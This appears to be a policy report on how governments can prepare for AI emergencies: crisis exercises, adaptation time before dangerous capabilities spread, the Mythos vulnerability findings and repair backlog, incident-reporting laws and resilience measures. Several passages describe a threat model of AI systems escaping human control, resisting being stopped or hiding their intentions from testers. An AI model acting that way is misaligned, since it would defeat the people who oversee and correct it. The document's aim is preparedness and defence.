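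Serving officials have taken part in similar exercises. In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day session with the think tank CIGI. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary and urges governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes more informative exercises. RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers.

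In the scenario, criminals use an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer, so taking action against the company means admitting a mistake. In the second half, another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards. Any influence ministers had over the first developer no longer helps them.

The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent much of their time arguing about whether they were facing one or a routine problem. They also found that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to such attacks. Both gaps would matter in almost any AI emergency, and governments could close them without knowing what the emergency will be. Some other findings came partly from the script. Shamir and colleagues report that ministers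 had to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks, but the exercise gave them no other account. The exercise is a reason to ask whether a real government would be equally dependent, but the answer depends on that government's technical staff and can't be learned from an invented model.

None of this work shows that practice helps people handle a later AI crisis. The reports record what players discussed, recommended or found difficult. A government could test the effect by borrowing the Scottish design: its ministries would practise in random order and, before the last group's turn, all of them would face a simulated crisis that none had seen. Assessors who did not know which ministries had practised could time how long each took to declare an emergency and reach the right people, and count the orders given by people without the authority to give them.

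Better performance in a simulation may not carry over to reality. A Cochrane review that Papageorgiou and colleagues describe covered 11 trials of interactive training for medical emergencies and concluded, from weak evidence, that the training might make little or no difference to whether patients survived. Governments face too few large crises to measure results as hospitals can, so they will probably have to judge rehearsals by simulated performance and by whether known gaps get closed.

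### Preparing for the wrong script

The most obvious objection to exercises is that people learn only the scenario they rehearse, so a government that repeats one scenario may become very good at managing a situation it should have prevented. Cygnus began in week seven of its pandemic and concentrated on treating the sick and coping with demand. Officials in Crimson Contagion also faced a disease that had been spreading for about seven weeks. Neither exercise gave much practice at finding the first cases and stopping them from spreading, which South Korea did very well in early 2020.

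The Cygnus planners brought participants in months ahead so that they could learn the scenario and train for it. This is sensible when the aim is to teach people a plan, but it makes the exercise a poor test of how they cope without one. To test that, organisers could hold some sessions without telling anyone beforehand what the emergency is or when it will start. They could also send a key specialist home, cut off the phones or have the AI company refuse to cooperate. Local teams in Cygnus relied heavily on a few specialists, and topics such as managing the dead could go undiscussed if the right one was absent.

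Organisers could leave the cause blank, since unforeseen events tend to do their damage through familiar systems. Officials could practise for a morning when card payments have stopped nationwide and nobody knows why. They would have to decide who investigates, who speaks to the public and how people buy food, and the organisers would not need to imagine the AI failure responsible. The aviation courses that did nothing for births are a reason not to make every session this general. A sensible programme would mix detailed scenarios about known dangers with open-ended ones, and use the results to check whether the open-ended ones help.

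The exercise would also have to run often. Papageorgiou and colleagues cite a Dutch study of obstetric teams in which modelling suggested that the benefits of training began to fade after about three months, and refresher sessions prevented more harm than a single course. Officials change jobs frequently, so a ministry can lose those benefits even faster than a maternity ward. Cygnus took more than two years to organise, partly because the response to Ebola interrupted the planning. Nobody can repeat an exercise of that size every few months, but a two-hour session like RAND's is feasible. A simpler exercise may teach almost as much, because an English trial found that obstetric staff learned as much in their own hospitals as in a high-technology simulation centre.

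Practice also achieves little if nobody fixes the problems it reveals. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* treats fixing them as necessary for an exercise to be effective. It cites a survey in which 42 of 104 countries had tested their influenza plans with a simulation in the previous five years, but that figure does not show how many were better prepared afterwards. Officials also have reasons not to be frank about what went wrong. The National Academies list worries about legal liability among the obstacles to useful reports, and note that the United States has no standard way of writing them.

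Governments would find it harder to shelve an exercise's findings if they tracked the fixes publicly. For each weakness, a government would name the person responsible, set a deadline and say what would count as fixing it. For the Cygnus finding on social care, each area might have to name enough care places for the patients its hospitals planned to discharge, and the next exercise would test whether those places could be filled. British ministers received the Cygnus report in 2017, but it was not officially published until 2020, so few outsiders could ask about progress. Publishing every weakness in a power grid would help attackers, so in such cases a government could publish only the number of overdue fixes and give the details to a parliamentary committee.

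Another objection to games about AI is that they may teach rivalry. When a game seats an American team opposite a Chinese one and gives each a technology to win, the setup encourages players to compete. If officials leave believing that serious countries race, the exercise may make a race more likely. The reply is that players also see where racing leads. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the games show how much cooperation matters for avoiding catastrophe, and someone who has watched an agreement collapse in a game may take more care over a real one.

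Either effect is possible, and facilitators' impressions can't settle which is more common. Organisers could ask players before and after a game how far they trust the other side and what they would give up for an agreement, then ask again some months later. They could also change the rules, letting half the groups start with a working treaty or a hotline, and have players switch countries partway through. If the groups with a hotline raced much less, governments would have some evidence that hotlines help, and organisers would see how much of the racing had come from the rules.

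## Whether there is time to adapt and room for mistakes

An exercise can show a ministry what it has to fix, but hiring staff, replacing old software and changing laws take months or years, and AI may become dangerous before then. The delay matters more when the harm can't be undone. A hospital may have a few terrible weeks after an attack and then improve its security, but a society that loses control of its AI systems may have no chance to correct its mistakes.

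### How much time defenders get

A dangerous AI capability tends to appear first in a few very expensive models and become cheap later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between its first appearance and wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During the buffer, people know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can build defences against it.

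Toner thinks governments can restrict the most powerful models at any given moment, because training them takes enormous computing clusters that are hard to hide. A fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, is much harder to restrict because, as Bernardi and colleagues noted, it keeps getting cheaper. A task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

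Toner therefore supports delay only as a way to gain time to prepare. Companies can keep their newest models private for a while, and researchers can get better at forecasting which dangerous capabilities will come next. Meanwhile, power companies can rework their security, health services can stockpile protective equipment, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Toner, who is not an expert on computer security or biology, offers these only as examples.

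A simple test of whether a society will be ready in time is

W + B ≥ D

W is the warning time between a credible forecast and the capability's first appearance, B is the buffer, and D is the time defenders need, counted from the forecast. Toner includes the warning time in the buffer, but separating them shows what each contributes.

Suppose forecasters predict two months in advance that an AI model will be able to break into hospital computer systems, and anyone can download a similar model six months after the first one appears. Defenders then have eight months to prepare. They need 14 months, six to build and test new security tools and eight to install them in 100 hospitals at a steady rate, so they would finish six months too late.

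When the gap opens, engineers have protected 25 hospitals and still have 75 to go. To measure the total exposure, count one "hospital-month" for each month that a hospital spends unprotected after criminals get the model:

| Situation | Time available | Time needed | Gap | Exposure in hospital-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 8 months | 14 months | 6 months | 225 |
| Buffer three months longer | 11 months | 14 months | 3 months | 56 |
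| Buffer six months longer | 14 months | 14 months | None | 0 |
| Tools built and tested beforehand | 8 months | 8 months | None | 0 |
| Warning and buffer both half as long | 4 months | 14 months | 10 months | 600 |

Three extra months halve the gap but cut the exposure by three-quarters, because fewer hospitals are still waiting and they wait for less time. Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treat a delay of a few months as little to gain from restricting AI. The delay could be valuable if engineers were already installing defences, but it would not help hospitals that did not start until the first attack.

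Building the tools beforehand works as well as doubling the buffer, and it doesn't require anyone to restrict a model. The general capacity that Wildavsky recommended helps meet the test in the same way. A danger that nobody foresaw comes without warning, and defenders may not start work until well into the buffer, but a hospital with working backups has already done part of that work.

A buffer can also end early. Someone might steal a model's weights or, as Toner warns, discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner does not "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

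### Mythos and the flaws it found

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it withheld the model from the public to give selected companies time to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers learned of them. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* says this programme, Project Glasswing, limited the model to a few major technology companies. The first participants included Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, as well as the bank JPMorgan Chase, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

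On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general release. Defenders outside the company had therefore had nine weeks to prepare. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. But the Glasswing companies could not use the first two of those months.

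The general release did not quite end the buffer, because safeguards still limited what criminals could do with the model. A model with published weights would end it, since users can remove the safeguards. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the same lead applies to hacking, criminals could have an equivalent of Mythos Preview by some time between October 2026 and April 2027. These dates are rough, because Amodei's estimate covers all Chinese models, including any that their developers keep closed.

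The model also arrived with less warning than planners might have expected. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research organisation Epoch AI, separates finding a flaw in software from writing an *exploit*, a working way to take advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. A planner who had extended that trend would have expected this much skill around November, so defences due in October would have seemed early but been ready six months after the model.

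Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million worth of free use, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with an older model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already searched. The security startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. If that is right, attackers already had part of the capability in April, and the buffer mainly covered exploits.

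Repairs have been much slower than discoveries, at least for software that belongs to other people. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, reports on a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to maintainers, the people who look after the software. About 4 per cent were therefore marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, since some maintainers may have fixed flaws before anyone updated the ledger. Maintainers had also had little time to deal with the latest reports.

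Anthropic did far better with its own systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in them. A company can order its own engineers to stop other work and fix flaws, but it can't order volunteers who maintain free software to do the same. If AI finds 1,000 flaws a month in such software and maintainers can fix 100, the backlog grows by 900 a month, and a longer buffer only gives it more time to grow. Even a finished fix doesn't protect users until they install it. WannaCry, for example, spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

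More than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, from the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, so most of the newly recorded flaws have not led to known attacks. But because the total has more than doubled, that share implies about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 the year before.

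The number of exploited flaws doesn't measure the damage either, since one flaw in a hospital's records system can matter more than a hundred in abandoned programs. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute found significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. As the journalist Tom Quinn reported, the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. So there is fairly good evidence that repairs have fallen behind, but poor evidence of how much attackers have gained. The absence of a disaster can't show that Anthropic was too cautious, because nobody knows what would have happened if it had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

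### Whether AI is speeding up

If AI progress doubles in speed, warnings and buffers may shrink by half, but a hospital still takes just as long to approve a contract. In the last row of the hospital table, this raises exposure from 225 hospital-months to 600.

The most striking evidence of a speed-up comes from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports the *loss* of the company's models on a fixed set of its code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, a loss of L means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−L), or about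 37 per cent for GPT-3.5, 40 per cent for GPT-4 and 47 per cent for the third model.

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate (0.06 ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.38 years), compared with 2.7 years at the old one. OpenAI does not know what those capabilities will be and says developers may not be testing for them yet. A government could use a forecast like this to decide when to have its emergency staff and money ready, but not which defences to build.

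How long the fast progress will last depends on what caused it. OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. The forum user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had trouble with pretraining for two years, solved it, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. If so, progress should slow once the company has caught up. OpenAI thinks progress could instead speed up, with AI bringing many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

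Loss also doesn't measure some kinds of progress. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A model could therefore become more dangerous while its loss stayed the same.

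After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times and says METR thinks AI itself is probably responsible for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of METR's report that matters most for forecasting.

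Other evidence points to slower change. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements could be true, since AI might be contributing a great deal while older sources of progress contribute less, or something may have changed within a few weeks.

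Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the usual tests exaggerate what AI can do because a computer can mark them as right or wrong, whereas real work is messier. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI handles much shorter tasks in research than forecasts based on those tests imply. The length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on some measures but none on WeirdML, a set of coding tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not concentrated their recent training on tasks of that kind, so progress may be fastest on whatever they train for.

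Businesses are changing more slowly still. A quarter of American firms use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. These figures support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that organisations will set the pace of AI's effects, and suggest governments will have some time to respond to changes in employment.

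Slow adoption is bad for defence, however. Hospitals, water companies and town councils have to get a budget approved before they can buy an AI security tool, while a criminal gang does not. Whatever slows the spread of AI through the economy may leave attackers ahead for longer, so evidence that AI's economic effects will be gradual does not show that defenders will be ready.

### What a six-week delay achieves

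Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and said no security incident had prompted the decision. According to Mathur, it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

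The AI Futures Project modelled the effect of delaying an Anthropic training run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is probably small because Anthropic's research would continue during the delay, so the run could start with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

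Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to one model after another. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if it kept doing so as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, if the requirement began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model.

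A delay of a few months would help the hospitals in the invented case, but only if the companies trailing Anthropic slowed down too. Criminals get a capability when those companies release it, so a delay by Anthropic alone may only shorten its lead. Lifland thinks developers would need many years to become confident that they could align superintelligence. If the United States is at most a year ahead of China, it can't gain those years by slowing down on its own, so Lifland wants an international agreement. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable and does not want authoritarian states to build such AI first.

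Outsiders also have to take the delay largely on trust. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month, and Tech Trenches believes it did postpone something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But other companies and governments are more likely to copy a delay if they can verify it.

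Anthropic's work on security could preserve far more time to adapt than the six-week delay adds. A thief who stole the weights of the company's next model could eliminate a buffer of many months.

### Which mistakes people can learn from

Arriving late is sometimes acceptable. Societies often improve their defences after something goes wrong, and whether they can do so with AI depends on how much of the damage people can undo:

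| Kind of harm | Example | Can people learn from the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | Criminals lock a hospital's files, and staff restore them from backups | Yes. Staff can find out how the attackers got in and stop the next attempt |
| Costly to reverse | A benefits agency lets AI decide claims and dismisses the officials who used to decide them | Partly. The agency can train new officials, but this takes years and costs a great deal |
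| Irreversible | AI systems escape human control, and nobody can regain it | Not from the event itself. People can learn only from smaller failures that come before it |

These categories describe what happens to a society, which can be little comfort to the victims. Patients may die while a hospital's computers are down. An AI-designed pandemic could kill millions of people, an irreversible harm to them and their families, and still leave governments and laboratories able to learn from it and prepare for another, as COVID-19 did.

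Staff at a hospital with locked files know at once that something is wrong, but the benefits agency may refuse valid claims for years before anyone sees a pattern. By then its experienced officials may have retired, leaving nobody who can tell a good decision from a bad one. Keeping a small group of people who still decide some claims themselves would make the mistake easier to notice and reverse.

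Recoverable harms can also become more serious when they come in quick succession. Suppose a hospital needs three weeks to restore its computers after an attack. If each new attack comes a year after the hospital has recovered from the last, its computers are down about 5 per cent of the time (3 weeks in every 55). If each comes four weeks after recovery, they are down about 43 per cent of the time (3 weeks in every 7). Staff can recover from each attack, but they have hardly any time to work out what went wrong, and patients can't rely on the hospital. More frequent attacks therefore make it more important to shorten repairs, even when nobody can prevent the attacks.

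The timing test has to be stricter for loss of control. Toner doubts that adaptation would work as well against this danger as against misuse. The buffer may not help either, because a dangerous AI system could act while still inside the company that built it, whereas a criminal has to wait until a model becomes available. Developers would need their defences in place before they first ran the system, so the condition becomes W ≥ D. With two months of warning and 14 months of work, the gap is 12 months instead of six.

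Partial defences also help less against an uncontrolled AI system. A health service that has protected 60 of its 100 hospitals is much safer than one that has protected none, but if Yudkowsky is right that humanity gets only one attempt, a single uncontrolled system could cause an irreversible catastrophe. A programme like Glasswing gives defenders time between a model's creation and its release, but this danger begins when the model is created. Lifland's waiting periods could help more, because they delay the creation of the most dangerous systems.

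## What preparedness would consist of, and how much of it exists

Extra time helps only institutions that can use it. What people in a society could do is therefore a better measure of preparedness than what its institutions own. A ministry could have good software, a detailed emergency plan and a full warehouse, but be unable to use them during an attack because the minister who must give approval can't be reached. People would need to notice that something was wrong, decide who acts, act with tools already in place, keep essential services running while they recovered, and change the rules afterwards. An outsider can test each of these abilities, and some require far less understanding of AI than others.

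### The measures on offer

The *International AI Safety Report* has a chapter on resilience, in which Bengio and colleagues sort measures by what they do about a shock. *Resistance* makes the shock less likely or less severe before it happens. *Absorption* keeps critical functions going while it lasts, *recovery* restores normal service, and *adaptation* changes the system so that later shocks do less damage. For cyberattacks that use AI, their examples are roughly these:

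| Function | What organisations can do |
|---|---|
| Resist | Require a second proof of identity at login, and look regularly for weaknesses to patch |
| Absorb | Divide networks into sections, isolate infected ones automatically, and run critical operations on backup equipment |
| Recover | Rebuild systems from offline copies without paying a ransom |
| Adapt | Reward better security, and report incidents so that others can learn from them |

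Many organisations took these measures before language models existed, and Bengio and colleagues drew their examples from risks that did not involve AI. Familiar measures have the advantage of existing suppliers and trained staff. But Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that any of them works against harm from AI. They consider the routines for responding to cyberattacks fairly mature and the software for detecting AI-generated content much less so.

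They also warn that people can't easily target measures without knowing which risks are most likely or most serious. Such knowledge matters more for screening synthetic DNA orders, where a company has to know which sequences are dangerous, than for general reserves such as backups.

### Noticing that something is wrong

An outsider could test how quickly a country notices serious AI incidents by asking for three dates from the most recent one: when it began, when somebody noticed it, and when a public body that could act heard about it. If nobody recorded the dates, the country probably notices such incidents late.

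Three American states have passed laws that should make the dates easier to find. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe their main terms:

| State | In force from | What large developers must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks and report incidents | 15 days for a report |
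| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents | 72 hours for a report |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Undergo independent audits | Every year from 2028 |

New York's law covers developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. The fine for a first violation is at most 1 million dollars, which is less than 0.2 per cent of any covered developer's revenue, so developers may worry more about the scandal than the fine. In Europe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others have signed a nonbinding code of practice under which they will track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office.

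Such reports may help regulators learn, but many will come too late for an emergency. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, an Estonian white paper (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), says AI can now combine several small software flaws into a serious attack in an afternoon. It calls for public bodies and operators of essential services to disclose important incidents within 24 hours, using wording and channels they have rehearsed.

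The state laws apply to companies that develop AI, but the first sign of trouble may come from a company that uses it, such as a water company. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* reports that regulators know little about where operators have installed AI or how much they depend on it, and that no method of monitoring this is widely used. RAND Europe and Britain's AI Security Institute are developing indicators of how exposed each sector is, what makes it fragile and how good its safeguards are.

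A recent British case shows how little may be clear even after people notice an attack. In late November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions took services offline because of a cyberattack. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools, but investigators had not established who was responsible, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Attacks may have increased that fast, or organisations may have become quicker to suspect AI and report it, and Burnham gave no breakdown that would help distinguish the two.

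People need almost no understanding of AI to notice that benefit payments have stopped. They need more to trace the failure to an AI system, and even more to write a reporting law, which has to define an incident before anyone has seen most kinds of incident. They are least able to notice when a system is hiding its intentions, and no reliable test for this exists.

### Deciding who acts

An auditor could test preparedness by phoning a ministry at three in the morning, describing a payment system that is behaving strangely, and asking who may order it offline and under which law. Raieste and colleagues suggest a harder test of whether a state can identify the critical systems exposed to a newly found flaw, and lawfully act on them, before an attacker gets in.

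The European officials who rehearsed an AI crisis had no agreed threshold for declaring one, so their governments might well have failed both tests. Burnham has announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, but this does not establish which officials may disconnect which systems.

It is not yet clear which agency would lead AI preparedness in the United States. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage risks across the AI sector. ARI (2026) wants the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, which would give the sector access to federal help with security, and wants the cybersecurity agency CISA to lead the work. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) points out that choosing a lead agency could be difficult because the Commerce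 and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy.

Raieste and colleagues propose setting out in law, in advance, the conditions under which officials could immediately isolate systems within their own country, with courts reviewing the decision afterwards. A regulator could also suspend an unsafe system, as an aviation authority grounds a fleet, or make its operator switch to a tested alternative. These powers are still proposals. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs helped write the paper and published it in June 2026 as a contribution to debate.

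Lawmakers can grant emergency powers without understanding much about AI, because they can define an emergency by its effects, such as hospitals losing access to their records. But a broad definition would also suit a government looking for an excuse to use them, while a narrow one might exclude an emergency that nobody foresaw. Time limits and quick court review help because they restrain officials without requiring anyone to predict the emergency. They help less if the emergency has stopped the courts from working.

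### Acting with tools already in place

The test is to ask when staff last used the tool, for real or in a drill, and how long it took. Raieste and colleagues say an alternative that has never carried real traffic doesn't count as a fallback.

In 2017, Estonia suspended the digital certificates on about 750,000 national identity cards because of a flaw in the cards' chip. Estonians use these certificates to prove who they are online, and the country kept working because people had other ways to do so. Preparing those alternatives required someone to expect that one method of identification would fail some day, but not to predict that particular flaw.

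Tools for dealing with AI systems themselves are less adequate. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The institute had no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. An official with full legal authority to stop such a system might therefore have no proven way to do so.

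This ability depends the most on prior understanding of the five. Engineers can build a second way to log in because they know what logging in is for and how it goes wrong. They would need to know how an AI system might resist control to build a tool that stops it from doing so.

### Keeping essential services running

An inspector could ask a hospital to switch off its main computer system for a day, with staff ready to turn it back on, and see whether patients still get their medicines. The inspector wouldn't need a theory of why the system might fail.

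No government could afford to protect every service to that standard. Raieste and colleagues propose that a state name in law the few functions it cannot do without, which they call the *Minimum Viable State*, and keep the list short. They sort everything else by how long people can manage without it:

- **Minutes.** This group is the Minimum Viable State itself, including control of the electricity grid, emergency phone lines, core payment systems and the population register. Each would need continuous independent audits and a rehearsed fallback.
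- **Hours to days.** Tax offices, ports and most health services can run in a reduced form for a while, but would have to publish targets for recovery.
- **Longer.** Small businesses and local government back offices would only have to meet a basic standard of security.

For each function in the first group, the government would also keep a register of what the function depends on, who supplies those things, and what to use if the supply stops. Without one, a service can fail because of something its managers don't control. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were late because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work.

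People who can work without AI may be the resource most likely to run short. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language that introductory courses rarely teach. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits going. RAND worries that young people will stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, and that employers will stop offering the training, before AI can reliably do the work. It proposes a reserve of workers for services such as power grids and health care. Governments would pay for training places, give experienced staff a reason to stay, have them write down what they know, and call the reserve in for regular drills.

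This ability may be getting weaker. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe to rely on. They expect AI gradually to replace staff who could have stepped in when it failed or something else went wrong. AI also helps to manage the grid that powers its data centres, so after a blackout, an operator could find that the software needed to restart the grid has no power.

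Two governments have warned of serious cyberattacks within two years. The Government Office of Estonia's *Cyber threats* says a successful attack with significant national effects is likely in that period, though protective measures have prevented a major impact so far. Britain's cyber agency said in November that the country should be ready for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure over the same period, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). A few days after the attack on the pensions ministry, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account, as The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports. The advice is sensible, but a second account gives little protection if both banks rely on the same payment system.

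### Changing the rules afterwards

An outsider could look for a rule that officials changed because of the last serious incident, find out how long the change took, and ask who checked whether the new rule worked better. Evidence that officials had dropped a useless rule would also be a good sign.

Governments have started to collect the information they would need to prepare, but there is little sign yet that they are using it. New York's first reports can't arrive before January 2027, and Illinois won't require an audit until 2028. Kapoor and Narayanan observed in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on an AI compact when they meet in Manchester in November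 2027, but acknowledges that the world can't wait that long to act.

Institutions can learn from an incident even if they didn't understand the danger beforehand. To do so, they need records, people who are free to say what went wrong, and enough of the organisation left to act on what they learn. After a loss of control over AI, too little of the organisation might remain.

### Scoring a country

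These tests are informal, and a government could pass them in one ministry and fail them in the next. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose something more systematic. Their method has two steps. They first define what they want to know, which is how well a society would withstand a given kind of AI risk, and divide it into three parts. Nobody can observe these parts directly, so the second step is to choose things that people can measure and that should go with them:

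| Part | What it covers | Possible indicators for cyberattacks | Possible indicators for chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely | Reliance on digital services | Population health and density |
| Coping capacity | Means of responding and recovering right after a shock | Number of security professionals, speed of patching | Stockpiles of medicines, specially trained medics |
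| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce risk over the medium and long term | Security standards, training of future specialists | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

The data can come from questionnaires for officials, from outside experts or from published statistics. When Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, they used public data and did not calculate an overall score. They had no definition of adequate resilience to measure the country against, and many of their sources were international rankings, which can show that Australia is ahead of its neighbours but not that it is ready. Even without a score, they found specific weaknesses that are useful for a minister to know about, including medical stockpiles and government agencies that did not follow good security practice.

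It is much more doubtful that a score could predict how a country would fare. The Global Health Security Index did not predict which countries would lose the most people early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and Gandhi and colleagues took some of their biological indicators for Australia from it. Other indicators are only rough proxies for what matters. One suggestion is to estimate the number of security professionals from the number of people using GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but few of those programmers have the job of responding when a hospital's network fails.

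Averages can also hide a fatal weakness. Suppose a response succeeds only if all five abilities work, and each works or fails independently. One country has a 90 per cent chance of getting each of them right. Another is certain to get four right but has only a 20 per cent chance of deciding in time who acts. Their average scores are close, at 90 and 84, but the first country has about a 59 per cent chance of a successful response (0.9⁵) and the second has a 20 per cent chance (1⁴ × 0.2). Real abilities can partly make up for one another, so the true gap would probably be smaller, but an index that simply adds up points would not show it.

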